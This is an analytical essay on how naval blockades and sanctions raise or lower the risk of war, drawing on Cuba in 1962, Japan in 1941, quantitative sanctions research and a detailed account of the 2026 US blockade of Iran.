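Stopping ships at sea brings armed crews close together, under orders their governments wrote without knowing what situations would arise. A captain may have only a few minutes to decide whether a ship that won't stop is defying him or has a broken radio.

The risk grows with the number of encounters. The coalition had boarded 964 ships off Iraq by the end of the Gulf War. If one boarding in a thousand ends in deaths, that many boardings carry about a 62 per cent chance of at least one deadly incident. Such an incident need not start a war, because governments can apologise, pay compensation or pretend not to know who fired. These responses are much harder when the dead are sailors of a great power and the public already knows.

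### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. But the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and a strike would have killed Soviet soldiers. Kennedy decided to stop further deliveries by sea and keep the strike in reserve.

Kennedy called the 1962 naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine" because his lawyers regarded a blockade as an act of war. The word also suited the operation's narrower scope, since the navy would stop missiles, bombers and their equipment but let food and fuel through. This limit made the operation harder to compare with the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948–49.

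The Soviet Union could veto any Security Council resolution authorising force. The State Department's lawyers did not want to claim self-defence, since nobody had attacked the United States and Moscow could have made the same claim about American missiles in Turkey. Washington therefore went to the Organization of American States. On 23 October 1962 its council voted 19 to none to recommend that members use all necessary measures, including force, to keep the weapons out of Cuba. Uruguay's delegate abstained because he had no instructions, and voted in favour the next day. The vote gave Kennedy political support, but the legal case was weak, because Article 53 of the UN Charter requires regional bodies to have the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action. American lawyers replied that a recommendation did not count as enforcement.

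The quarantine took effect on the morning of 24 October. Khrushchev had ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn round the day before, and the Kimovsk, with missiles aboard, was already hundreds of miles away when reports arrived that Soviet ships had stopped. Kennedy's advisers mistook this for a last-minute retreat. Kennedy let the tanker Bucharest through on 25 October after it identified itself by radio. The first ship the navy boarded, on 26 October, was the Marucla, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter. Boarding it showed that the quarantine was real without putting American sailors on a Soviet ship. The boarding party found trucks and spare parts and let it continue.

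Kennedy could choose which freighter to board, but he had far less control over encounters with Soviet submarines. On 27 October American destroyers found the submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. The crew were exhausted, the air was foul, and they had lost radio contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer's later account, parts of which other Soviet veterans have disputed, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, helped to calm him. B-59 surfaced without either side firing on the other.

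That day Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy decided not to retaliate immediately. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. In public the United States pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles under inspection. Khrushchev announced their withdrawal the next morning.

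The quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. It mainly gave Kennedy and Khrushchev several days to negotiate, while the American forces gathering in Florida made delay dangerous for Khrushchev. He agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for concessions, including an American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Because that promise stayed secret for years, many people learned from the crisis that a firm naval stoppage is enough to make an opponent back down.

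### Attacking before the stocks run out

War destroys lives and property, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. First, they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which they cannot trust each other to keep a settlement because one state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

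Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over assets that affect later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In each case power shifts quickly and by a large amount. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this mechanism to advanced AI.

The argument fits into one condition. A declining state prefers war now if

p1 − cD > w + (1 − w)(p2 + cR)

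The whole stake is worth 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a later war with the lower probability p2. War would cost the declining state cD and the rising state cR, both measured as shares of the stake. The weight w is the share of the stake's value that belongs to the present period, before power shifts.

The left side is what the declining state expects from fighting today, and the right side is the best peaceful deal it can hope for. The rising state can give it everything in the present period, which is worth w. Later, the rising state could get 1 − p2 − cR by fighting and will accept no less, so it leaves the declining state at most p2 + cR. It may promise more today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

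Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war now is p1 = 0.7, each side would lose cD = cR = 0.1 by fighting, and the present has weight w = 0.1 against the future's 0.9. War now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.3, peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.6, peace can be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, so the two sides can settle. The declining state attacks if its later chance of winning will be below about 0.46.

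The speed of the decline also matters. If the fall to 0.3 is so slow that half the stake's value belongs to the present period, peace can be worth 0.70 to the declining state, so it waits.

The condition can hold even for a state that would probably lose the war. With the original costs and weight, a state that would win today with probability 0.3 and would have no chance later expects 0.20 from war and at most 0.19 from peace, so it prefers war.

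Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic growth rarely shifts power suddenly. A fuel cut-off can shift it within two years, because tanks and ships cannot move without fuel. Monteiro and Debs also cite the finding that trade supports peace only while states do not fear being cut off.

Sanctions can also remove a reason to avoid war, because two countries that have already stopped trading with each other have no trade left to lose by fighting. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars*, use a trade model to estimate that Ukraine's economic separation from Russia after 2014 reduced its economic exposure to a war but raised the probability of one by more than five percentage points. The direction of this estimate is more persuasive than its size, since it comes from a model of one pair of countries.

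An embargo shifts power, but the enforcing government can stop this shift, unlike most others. The target can therefore make a deal to restore its supplies instead of attacking. But if the enforcer can cut off those supplies again after the target has withdrawn its troops or dismantled its factories, the commitment problem returns.

Another objection, from Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2007), is that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. A state that attacks and then negotiates may face the same untrustworthy opponent as before. The objection is weaker when the attacker can seize what it lacks.

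### Japan, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. The United States restricted exports gradually. In July 1940 it began requiring licenses for sales of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron, and in September, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it announced a ban on all scrap exports. President Roosevelt let sales of ordinary oil continue because he feared that stopping them would make Japan seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

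In late July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within bomber range of British Malaya. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permission to pay for anything. Britain and the Dutch authorities took similar steps. Many historians think Roosevelt meant to let some oil through. But the officials who controlled the frozen money, including Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson, never released it, and oil shipments stopped. By the time Roosevelt understood how complete the cut-off was, apparently in early September, relaxing it would have looked like a retreat. Other historians think he knew earlier and let it happen.

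The head of Japan's naval staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor at the end of July that the country's oil would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. On 5 November the government's Planning Board presented a more detailed forecast at a conference before the emperor. The forecast started from a stock of 8.4 million kilolitres and set aside 1.5 million as a minimum reserve, leaving 6.9 million to use.

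| Million kilolitres | First year of war | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic and synthetic oil | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Oil from the Dutch East Indies | 0.30 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Consumption | 5.20 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Left at the end of the year | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

On these figures, Japan's usable oil stock would run out about eighteen months into a war if it captured no oil, as Nagano had said. With captured oil, the stock would fall to 0.15 million kilolitres, about eleven days' consumption, before slowly recovering. The forecast made war look barely possible, and only if Japan took the oilfields quickly.

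Waiting looked worse than fighting, because every month of negotiation used up Japan's fuel and the United States had ordered an enormous fleet in 1940. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American one in 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. In the condition above, p1 was low but p2 was close to zero.

On 6 September the leaders agreed to prepare for war by late October if diplomacy had not succeeded. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe, who wanted more time to negotiate, resigned in October, and General Hideki Tojo replaced him. On 20 November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil and the release of its assets. American officials drafted a three-month truce with limited trade, but Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped it after China objected. On 26 November he instead proposed a settlement under which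 Japan would leave both Indochina and China. Japan's leaders approved war on 1 December and attacked Hawaii, Malaya and the Philippines a week later.

There is a strong case that war was coming anyway. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, Japan's leaders had approved an advance to the south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan and the United States disagreed fundamentally about China, and the American naval programme would have worried Japan's leaders with or without an embargo. Continued oil sales might only have delayed the war and given Japan more fuel to fight it.

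The evidence still suggests that the oil cut-off determined when Japan fought. Japan had tolerated the narrower restrictions of 1940, and several naval leaders doubted that they could win a long war with the United States, but the loss of oil gave Japan a deadline. The timing may have mattered a great deal, because the Soviet army began its counter-attack outside Moscow on 5 December 1941. A Japanese government still deliberating in the spring would have known that Germany had failed to win quickly, and might have been less willing to go to war.

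The attack gave Japan the oilfields, but American submarines sank the tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

### When the enforcing government turns to force

In 1990–91, the American-led coalition gave sanctions against Iraq less than six months before it began bombing. Part of the pressure to fight came from the troops sent to support the sanctions. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided to send about 200,000 more, which made an attack possible and made a year of waiting expensive and uncomfortable. American troops also went into Panama and Venezuela after economic pressure had failed to remove their rulers.

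Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, models escalation as a sequence of choices. A government first threatens sanctions, then imposes them, and then considers force. It moves to the next step only if the target refuses to comply and the issue matters enough to justify the added losses. Weakly committed governments tend to drop out, so those that reach the last step are the most prepared to fight.

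Venteicher had the necessary data for 554 sanctions threats made between 1971 and 2000. The target gave in to 136 of them, the threatening government backed down from 118, and it imposed sanctions in the other 300 cases. Governments rated as weakly committed made 66 of the 118 retreats, and those rated as strongly committed made 10. Among the cases with both a threat and sanctions, 73 military disputes followed within a year. Strongly committed governments began 46 of these, moderately committed ones began 27, and weakly committed ones began none. However, people who rate commitment in such cases know how they ended, and may rate a government as committed partly because it acted.

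Scholars disagree about why the target doesn't back down earlier. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, emphasise the politics of democracies that impose sanctions. Voters and companies in a democracy want sanctions that cost them little, and the target may take these as a sign of weakness. The target therefore holds out, but the democracy's leaders cannot easily retreat because they have committed themselves in public and will look weak if they give up.

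Venteicher objects that every government tries to hurt its opponent while losing little itself, and that targets know this, so small losses need not suggest weak resolve. Neuman (2016), in *Signals or substitutes*, gives a different reason to doubt a sanctioning government's resolve. A leader who was ready to fight could have threatened force directly, so choosing sanctions first suggests that the leader is not ready. If Neuman is right, an enforcer that does intend to fight should say so early, because the target may otherwise discount the danger until the bombing starts.

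### Retaliation in another place

Targets often cannot break the sanctions or defeat the navy enforcing them, but they can still hurt the enforcer or its allies where they are more vulnerable. In 1962, Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union would answer pressure on Cuba by closing the roads to West Berlin. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and Western troops could not have defended it for long.

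On 4 July 2019 British marines helped Gibraltar seize the Grace 1, a tanker carrying Iranian oil, on suspicion that it was taking the oil to Syria in breach of EU sanctions. Two weeks later Iran's Revolutionary Guards seized the British-flagged tanker Stena Impero in the Strait of Hormuz, where a British frigate was too far away to stop them. Gibraltar released the Grace 1 in August, and Iran released the Stena Impero in September.

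In 2019 the United States was trying to stop Iran's oil exports entirely. In June Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off shortly before they were due. In September drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants and briefly halved the country's output. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran, which denied it. Doubt about who is responsible makes indirect retaliation attractive to a weaker state, and it also means the victim may strike back at the wrong party.

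### Ships and trade of third states

Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War led Germany to attack the merchant ships that supplied Britain. The German naval staff calculated in December 1916 that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would make Britain ask for peace within five months. The staff knew that sinking neutral ships without warning would probably bring the United States into the war, but expected to win before American troops could affect the outcome. The submarine campaign began on 1 February 1917. The United States broke off relations two days later and declared war on 6 April, after submarines had sunk several American ships and newspapers had published a German proposal for an alliance with Mexico. Sinkings passed the monthly target that spring, but Britain survived by grouping ships into convoys.

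An enforcer can also provoke countries outside the dispute into war. During its war with Napoleon, Britain restricted neutral trade with Europe and forced sailors from American ships into its navy. The United States declared war on 18 June 1812. Two days earlier, the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions, but the news took weeks to cross the Atlantic.

Governments do not always fight over such incidents. In May 2010 Israeli commandos boarded the Mavi Marmara, a Comoros-registered ship that was trying to break the blockade of Gaza, and killed nine activists, most of them Turkish citizens. A tenth died later of his wounds. Turkey recalled its ambassador and later downgraded relations, but did not use force. Israel apologised in 2013 and then agreed to pay the families $20 million. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid a war, including close ties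 to the United States.

Other states may also take advantage of a country under sanctions. In *Sanctioning Violence*, Peterson and Drury (2011) studied pairs of states between 1914 and 2000 and found that one state was more likely to begin a military dispute with the other if a third state had sanctioned it, particularly if that third state was a large democracy. They argue that sanctions mark the country as an acceptable target. The pattern may also arise because governments that behave badly enough to attract sanctions have also quarrelled with their neighbours.

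### Counting sanctions and military disputes

Most statistical studies count militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from war to minor incidents, such as one in 1995 when a Nicaraguan coastguard boat stopped four Honduran fishing boats and arrested their crews (Petrescu 2010, *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*). A higher risk of such disputes is therefore not the same as a higher risk of war.

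Lektzian and Sprecher found that between 1948 and 1998, military force was significantly more likely after sanctions, especially when the sanctioning state was a democracy. Venteicher counted 639 cases of sanctions and 183 disputes that the sanctioning state began within a year of a sanction, or about 29 disputes per hundred cases. The ratio was 22 per hundred when the government had first threatened sanctions and 36 when it had not. Venteicher suggests that governments that skip the warning are more determined, or that a threat gives both sides a chance to learn what the other will accept.

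The pattern changed after the Cold War.

| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions per year | 10.4 | 40.1 |
| Military disputes per year | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Share of sanctions followed by a dispute | 47% | 21% |
| Share of disputes preceded by sanctions | 10% | 40% |

In the later period, sanctions became a much weaker predictor of military disputes, even though more disputes followed sanctions. Both were possible because governments imposed sanctions about four times as often as before.

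Venteicher also controlled for trade, relative power, alliances, distance and democracy. For 1990–2000, the coefficient for sanctions was 0.262, with a standard error of 0.131. If this is read as a logistic regression coefficient, sanctions raised the odds of a dispute in the following year by about 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost nothing to 68 per cent. Disputes occurred in roughly 0.65 per cent of the yearly observations, so the increase for an average pair of countries is about 0.2 percentage points. For sanctions by the United States, the odds were about 2.8 times as high.

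Venteicher concludes that the link has grown stronger since the Cold War, but the evidence is mixed. In the same type of model, the coefficient for 1971–1989 was larger, at 0.325, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A different model, which estimates the time until a dispute begins, does show a stronger link in the later period.

The main objection to all these findings is selection. Governments impose sanctions on countries they already consider dangerous and would be more likely to fight anyway. Drezner's model of repeated disputes, which explains why rivals are reluctant to concede, also implies that governments expecting frequent conflict are more willing to impose sanctions. Fighting can also cause sanctions, and a long-running dispute may produce both.

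Controls for distance and trade do not measure how bitter a quarrel is. Researchers would ideally compare equally serious disputes with and without sanctions, but they can rarely find such pairs. More than one in five sanctions preceded a dispute in the 1990s, over thirty times the average yearly rate, but after controls, sanctions were associated with an estimated increase of only 30 per cent in the odds. Much of the raw difference therefore probably comes from which countries impose sanctions on each other. The studies are good evidence that sanctions are a warning sign of fighting, but much weaker evidence that they cause it.

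### Sanctions in place of war

Leaders under pressure to respond can impose sanctions when their voters would not accept a war. Goenner (2006) argues in *Economic War and Democratic Peace* that the public finds sanctions more acceptable than force, so the habits that keep democracies from fighting each other do less to restrain economic conflict between them. Without sanctions, some of those disputes would probably have ended in protest rather than war, but a few might have escalated.

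Venteicher cites a 1997 study by Morgan and Schwebach in which sanctions were associated with less military conflict. That result had a p-value of 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance. Their stronger finding was that a large gap in military power makes fighting less likely, because the weaker side tends to concede.

The commitment problem provides a more precise argument for sanctions. A state may attack a rival to stop it from growing stronger. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) shows with a formal model and two historical cases that sanctions can slow the rival's rise enough to remove the reason for attacking. In the earlier example, the declining state attacked when its later chance of winning was 0.3 and could settle when it was 0.6. If sanctions on the rising state's weapons programme keep that chance at 0.6 instead of 0.3, they prevent a war even though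 the programme continues and its leaders concede nothing. These sanctions would be classed as a failure in a study that counts only concessions.

*Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, a Peace Science Digest summary of McCormack and Pascoe's work, reports that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can raise it. Sanctions that are too weak leave the enforcer afraid of the target's future strength, and very destructive ones can make the target the declining state, as happened to Japan. A ban on centrifuge parts slows a bomb programme without stopping an army's trucks, whereas a ban on all oil stops both. An enforcer may not know how much pressure is safe, because that depends on the target's stocks and on how its leaders judge their prospects.

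Sanctions may also discourage later aggression. Petrescu found that about 76 per cent of countries that had taken part in a military dispute entered a different one within five years. Sanctions imposed because of the first dispute reduced the probability of another by 8 per cent, but only if the country or coalition imposing them had an economy at least a hundred times the size of the target's. Large falls in trade or aid that no government had announced as a sanction made no difference, which suggests that the public message mattered as well as the economic loss.

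That result is based on only thirty sanctioned countries. It also concerns later disputes, mostly with different opponents, so it does not contradict the finding that force often follows sanctions in the original dispute. The condition about economic size excludes the hardest cases for enforcement, since no country or coalition has an economy a hundred times as large as that of China or the United States.

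## The blockade of Iran in 2026

The American economy is dozens of times the size of Iran's, but decades of US sanctions had not made Iran give up its nuclear programme. In April 2026 the United States went further and blockaded Iran's ports, closing them to merchant ships of every country. It lifted the blockade in June, reimposed it in July and was still enforcing it on 4 December.

The blockade began in the seventh week of a war. By then the United States and Israel had bombed Iran and killed its supreme leader, and Iran had stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The case therefore cannot show what a peacetime blockade would do, or whether one would start a war. It is still the best recent evidence of how a modern navy enforces a blockade and how much trade it can stop.

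### From the first air strikes to the blockade

On 28 February American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran and killed Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade had passed through the strait. Iran laid mines and fired on merchant ships, but later let some vessels through for a toll of up to $2 million.

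Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April. The strait was supposed to reopen, but Iran kept restricting traffic after Israel attacked Lebanon. American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April but failed to agree. President Trump then announced that the US Navy would stop "any and all Ships" trying to enter or leave the strait.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, imposed a narrower blockade. Its notice of 13 April closed the whole Iranian coast to ships of every flag, but left ships free to use the strait on their way to and from other countries. It also let in food, medical supplies and other essentials after inspection. The American legal publication Lawfare argues that a total blockade of the strait would be illegal, but that a blockade of an enemy's ports during a war can be lawful.

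On 16 April CENTCOM issued a new notice that claimed a much wider right to search and seize ships anywhere in the world outside neutral waters. It covered all Iranian ships, any ship under US Treasury sanctions, and any ship suspected of carrying contraband (goods that could help Iran's war effort).

The next day Iran declared the strait open to commercial ships for as long as a truce in Lebanon lasted. Trump kept the blockade in place, and on 18 April Iran closed the strait again, citing the blockade. On 7 May American aircraft struck military sites in Iran after Iranian forces had targeted American warships.

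On 14 June the two governments announced an agreement to end the war and reopen the strait. Their presidents signed it on 17 June, and CENTCOM lifted the blockade the next day. The agreement soon stalled. Fighting resumed on 8 July and the blockade on 14 July. Later that month, *US Redirects 12 Ships in Iran Blockade* (IANS, 2026) reported a thirteenth consecutive night of strikes on Iranian military targets. By late November the war had settled into a "quiet stalemate", according to Scripps News' *US military disables merchant ship trying to run blockade of Iranian ports*.

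In early November CENTCOM also announced Task Force Iron Gate to restrict the movement of weapons and sanctioned goods across Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea, as Al-Monitor's *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026) reports. American warships cannot reach the Caspian, which has no natural outlet to the ocean, and Iran has land borders with seven countries. The task force is based in Tampa, Florida.

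### What the United States demanded

The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, set out the official aims of the war in a statement of 21 April, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces. They were to ensure that Iran "will never have nuclear weapons", and also to destroy its offensive missiles, its missile factories, and its navy and other security infrastructure. Rubinstein did not mention the Strait of Hormuz among these aims; Iran closed it only after the attack.

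The blockade notices of 13 and 16 April specify which vessels the navy will stop, but not what Iran must do to end the blockade. The Russian news agency Interfax, in *ВМС США перехватили 163 торговых судна с момента возобновления блокады Ирана*, describes the original purpose as making Iran lift its restrictions on shipping through the strait. By 21 November CENTCOM was describing the blockade as a way to stop Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, from exporting billions of dollars' worth of crude oil (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US-Iran Tensions Escalate As CENTCOM Disables Commercial Vessel In Gulf Of Oman*). Gramer, in *U.S. strikes vessel attempting blockade run near Iran*, reports that as of late November the United States was demanding that Iran give up its nuclear programme and allow free commercial navigation through the strait.

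The June agreement is a better guide to American priorities than any of these statements. The United States lifted the blockade in return for a deal that both governments presented as ending the war and reopening the strait. The American demand that Iran give up its nuclear programme was real, but Washington was willing to end the blockade before Iran had met it, and Iran was still refusing in November.

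Combining several demands also makes it harder for the target to yield. Iran's leaders would have to give up both the nuclear programme and their control over the strait, their best means of hurting the United States and its allies. They would also need to believe that yielding would end the blockade for good, even though the previous relief lasted less than four weeks.

### Ships turned back, disabled and boarded

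CENTCOM publishes running totals of the ships it has "redirected" (turned back on American orders) and "disabled" (damaged so that they could not continue). It restarted its count in July, so the two blockades have separate totals.

| | First blockade, 13 April to 18 June | Second blockade, from 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Ships redirected (US military claim) | 135 by 11 June | 163 by 3 December |
| Ships disabled (US military claim) | 9 by 11 June | 6 by 27 November |
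| Crew killed in these attacks | 3, according to Indian officials | None reported |
| Crude exports prevented (US military claim) | $4.8 billion by 1 May | $25 billion by 16 October, possibly including the first blockade |

During the first blockade, American forces fired on ships more often as the weeks passed. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Says U.S. Forces Redirected 72 Ships in Iran Blockade* reports four disabled ships by mid-May, and JNS's *CENTCOM has redirected 121 vessels, disabled 5 in Iran blockade* (2026) reports five by 1 June. The total rose to nine in the next ten days.

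The second blockade began slowly. *US says naval blockade against Iran remains in effect* (Kurt, 2026) reports that 12 ships had been redirected by 25 July, and *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) reports that the 130th turned back on 5 October. CENTCOM redirected about eleven ships a week between those dates but only about four a week from 5 October to 3 December, most likely because fewer owners were willing to try to get through. A fall in redirections can therefore mean that a blockade is working better, and a high total does not measure how much trade it has stopped. The totals may also count some ships more than once. CENTCOM says the tanker Lavine tried to get through four times before American forces disabled it on 24 July.

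The estimates of Iran's financial losses warrant more caution. On 1 May the Pentagon estimated that Iran had lost $4.8 billion and said that 31 tankers holding 53 million barrels of Iranian oil could not leave the Gulf. At about $90 a barrel, that oil would be worth $4.8 billion, so the estimate seems to be the value of cargo waiting in tankers, which Iran could still sell if the blockade ended. The estimate works out at about $270 million a day, while Trump had claimed $500 million a day.

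Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, gave the figure of $25 billion on 16 October. In 2025 Iran earned an estimated $48 billion from crude oil and condensate (a very light oil), or about $130 million a day. At that rate it would have earned about $12 billion between 14 July and 16 October, and about $21 billion over both blockades up to then. Cooper's total is therefore plausible if it covers both blockades. If it covers only the second, it implies much higher prices or sales than in 2025.

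### From a warning to a missile

On 19 April the destroyer USS Spruance ordered the Touska, an Iranian-flagged container ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, to turn away, and repeated the warnings over six hours. When the crew refused, the destroyer fired warning shots and then several rounds from its five-inch gun into the engine room. American marines then boarded and seized the ship. According to Reuters, it was probably carrying equipment that the United States considered useful to Iran's military.

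Iran called the seizure piracy. It launched drones at American ships, apparently without damaging any, and seized two container ships near the strait, one registered in Liberia and the other in Panama, neither of which was fighting Iran. According to an analysis in Just Security, the American seizure was lawful because a country at war may capture its enemy's merchant ships and the crew had ignored clear warnings.

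The Lian Star was registered in Gambia, which had no part in the war. On 29 May it was crossing the Gulf of Oman towards an Iranian port. CENTCOM says its forces gave more than 20 warnings before an aircraft fired a Hellfire missile into the engine room. Its statement does not mention warning shots or an attempt to board. An aircraft can stop a ship without putting the blockading force's sailors at risk, and there were fewer stages between the radio call and the attack than with the Touska.

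A missile aimed at a ship's engine room can still kill the crew. In June 2026 American forces struck the Palau-registered tanker Settebello, and Indian officials said that three Indian sailors had died. The head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, condemned the attack. Palau could not realistically retaliate, because the United States is responsible for its defence under a treaty. Just Security also lists attacks in the spring of 2026 on ships registered in Botswana and Guinea-Bissau.

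These flag states had little to do with the voyages and could not resist the US Navy. The attacks show that a great power can fire on ships from such countries without starting another war, but they don't show how the United States would treat a ship under Chinese naval escort, or how China would respond if the United States fired on one.

The notice of 16 April affected outsiders far from the Gulf. On 21 April American forces boarded the tanker Tifani in the Bay of Bengal, carrying about 1.9 million barrels of Iranian oil that it had loaded before the blockade began. The Tifani was reportedly registered in Botswana, but American officials called it stateless, and a shipping record listed its flag as "not known". If it was stateless, a warship could board it to check its nationality even in peacetime. The boarding was much harder to justify as a search for contraband, because contraband must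 be on its way to the enemy and this oil was leaving Iran.

### The dispute over legality

The Trump administration accepts that a blockade is a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, so it needs one of the Charter's exceptions. Rubinstein's statement claims self-defence on behalf of both the United States and Israel, which had asked for help. The statement also describes the attack of 28 February as the latest round of an armed conflict already under way. On that view, the United States did not need a new Iranian attack to justify it.

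Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) notes that this explanation came almost two months after the war began. Critics consider the war illegal, including the blockade.

In April, Iran's main objection was that the blockade violated the ceasefire. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the blockade an act of war, and its UN ambassador asked the secretary-general to intervene after the seizure of the Touska. The American position was awkward because Washington claimed that a ceasefire was in force and that hostilities had ended, while it used powers over foreign ships that exist only in an armed conflict. Suspending air strikes does not necessarily end a conflict in law, so the United States could argue that it still had those powers, but it would then have to give up its claim that hostilities were over. Iran's objection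 is weaker against the second blockade, which began after the two sides had resumed fighting.

Lawyers who leave aside the legality of the war tend to approve of the blockade of Iranian ports. Just Security's analysis of the April notices finds that the United States declared the blockade publicly, applied it to all flags and had enough ships to enforce it. It rejects the US claim that it may board any ship under Treasury sanctions, because no manual of naval warfare recognises such a right. It also questions whether oil is contraband merely because it supports Iran's economy. Traditionally, a navy had to show that such cargo was meant for the enemy's military.

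Scholars in the other camp object to using force against neutral ships. *Use of force against neutral ships outside territorial waters* (2022) takes the strictest position, arguing that a navy may search a ship only on specific suspicion. A blockade stops every ship regardless of cargo, so on this view a navy cannot enforce one against neutral ships beyond territorial waters. That would rule out most of what CENTCOM has done in the Gulf of Oman. It would also leave very little of the law of blockade in use, and there is no sign that the major naval powers accept this view.

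Both camps regard Iran's closure of the strait as illegal, because it cuts off the ports of countries that are not at war. Foreign governments mostly judged the American blockade on policy grounds. China called it "irresponsible and dangerous", and Britain, Australia and the European Union declined to support it.

### Exports stopped

Some ships got through the first blockade. CENTCOM said on 15 April that none had, but five days later Lloyd's List, a shipping publication, counted at least 26 Iranian-linked ships that had passed the American line in either direction. Eleven of them were tankers leaving with Iranian cargo. One large tanker kept close to the coasts of Pakistan and India, where the United States could not lawfully enforce the blockade, until it reached the Strait of Malacca.

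The second blockade stopped nearly all crude exports by sea. The most convincing evidence is a statement by Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, on 19 August that oil exports had effectively ceased. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Iran was living on income from oil that had left in tankers before July. The full loss of income therefore came some time after the shipments stopped.

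*US challenges Iran over Hormuz blockade* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports an estimate that Iran still earned about $1 billion during the blockade from more than 180 cargoes of cooking gas, refined fuels, bitumen and petrochemicals. That is equal to about 2 per cent of its 2025 earnings from crude and condensate. The estimate is based on ship-tracking data and market prices, but Iran may have had to sell below those prices.

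The second blockade has clearly succeeded in denying Iran revenue, and achieved more in two months than years of financial sanctions. Cooper said that it had interfered with the Guards' payments to allied armed groups abroad, although only the US military has claimed this. The success depended on Iran's geography, because most of the country's oil left by tanker from a few terminals on one coast, and every tanker had to pass through waters that the US Navy could watch from the air.

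### Imports stopped

The blockade has been less complete for imports, partly by design. CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said in early December that American forces had let about 115 ships through on humanitarian grounds in recent months. Iran also kept its land routes and its access to Russia and Kazakhstan across the Caspian, although Israeli aircraft had bombed naval installations there before the April ceasefire.

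Lorries and trains are a poor substitute for ships. By September importers faced higher costs and long delays, and a shortage of spare parts was making it harder to keep vehicles running. Inflation had reached 70 per cent, though the war, the older sanctions and the collapse of the currency also contributed to that.

The exemption for food and medicine does not protect civilians from such losses, because an Iranian family may find food in the shops but be unable to afford it. The blockade has also removed most of the foreign currency Iran uses to pay for imports.

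The United States has meanwhile tried to close the other routes. It imposed sanctions on aviation and land transport, created Task Force Iron Gate and pressed Iraq to act against oil smuggling. These efforts depend on the cooperation of Iran's neighbours, some of which profit from the trade. In 2024 smugglers took millions of litres of Iranian fuel into Pakistan every day.

### What Iran has conceded

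As of late November, Iran had made no public nuclear concession in return for an end to the blockade. It still refused to give up its nuclear programme and insisted that the United States lift the blockade before any meaningful negotiations. Stopping oil tankers does not directly affect the programme, because Iran mines its own uranium and builds its own centrifuges. The blockade can affect the programme only by leaving the government with less money or by persuading its leaders to stop.

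A supporter of the policy could reply that nearly five months is a short time. But as with sanctions, Iran's leaders would have had reason to yield early if they had expected the blockade to last and become unbearable. They may expect American voters or allies to tire of it first. They may also believe that a country without nuclear weapons or control of the strait would be easier to attack again.

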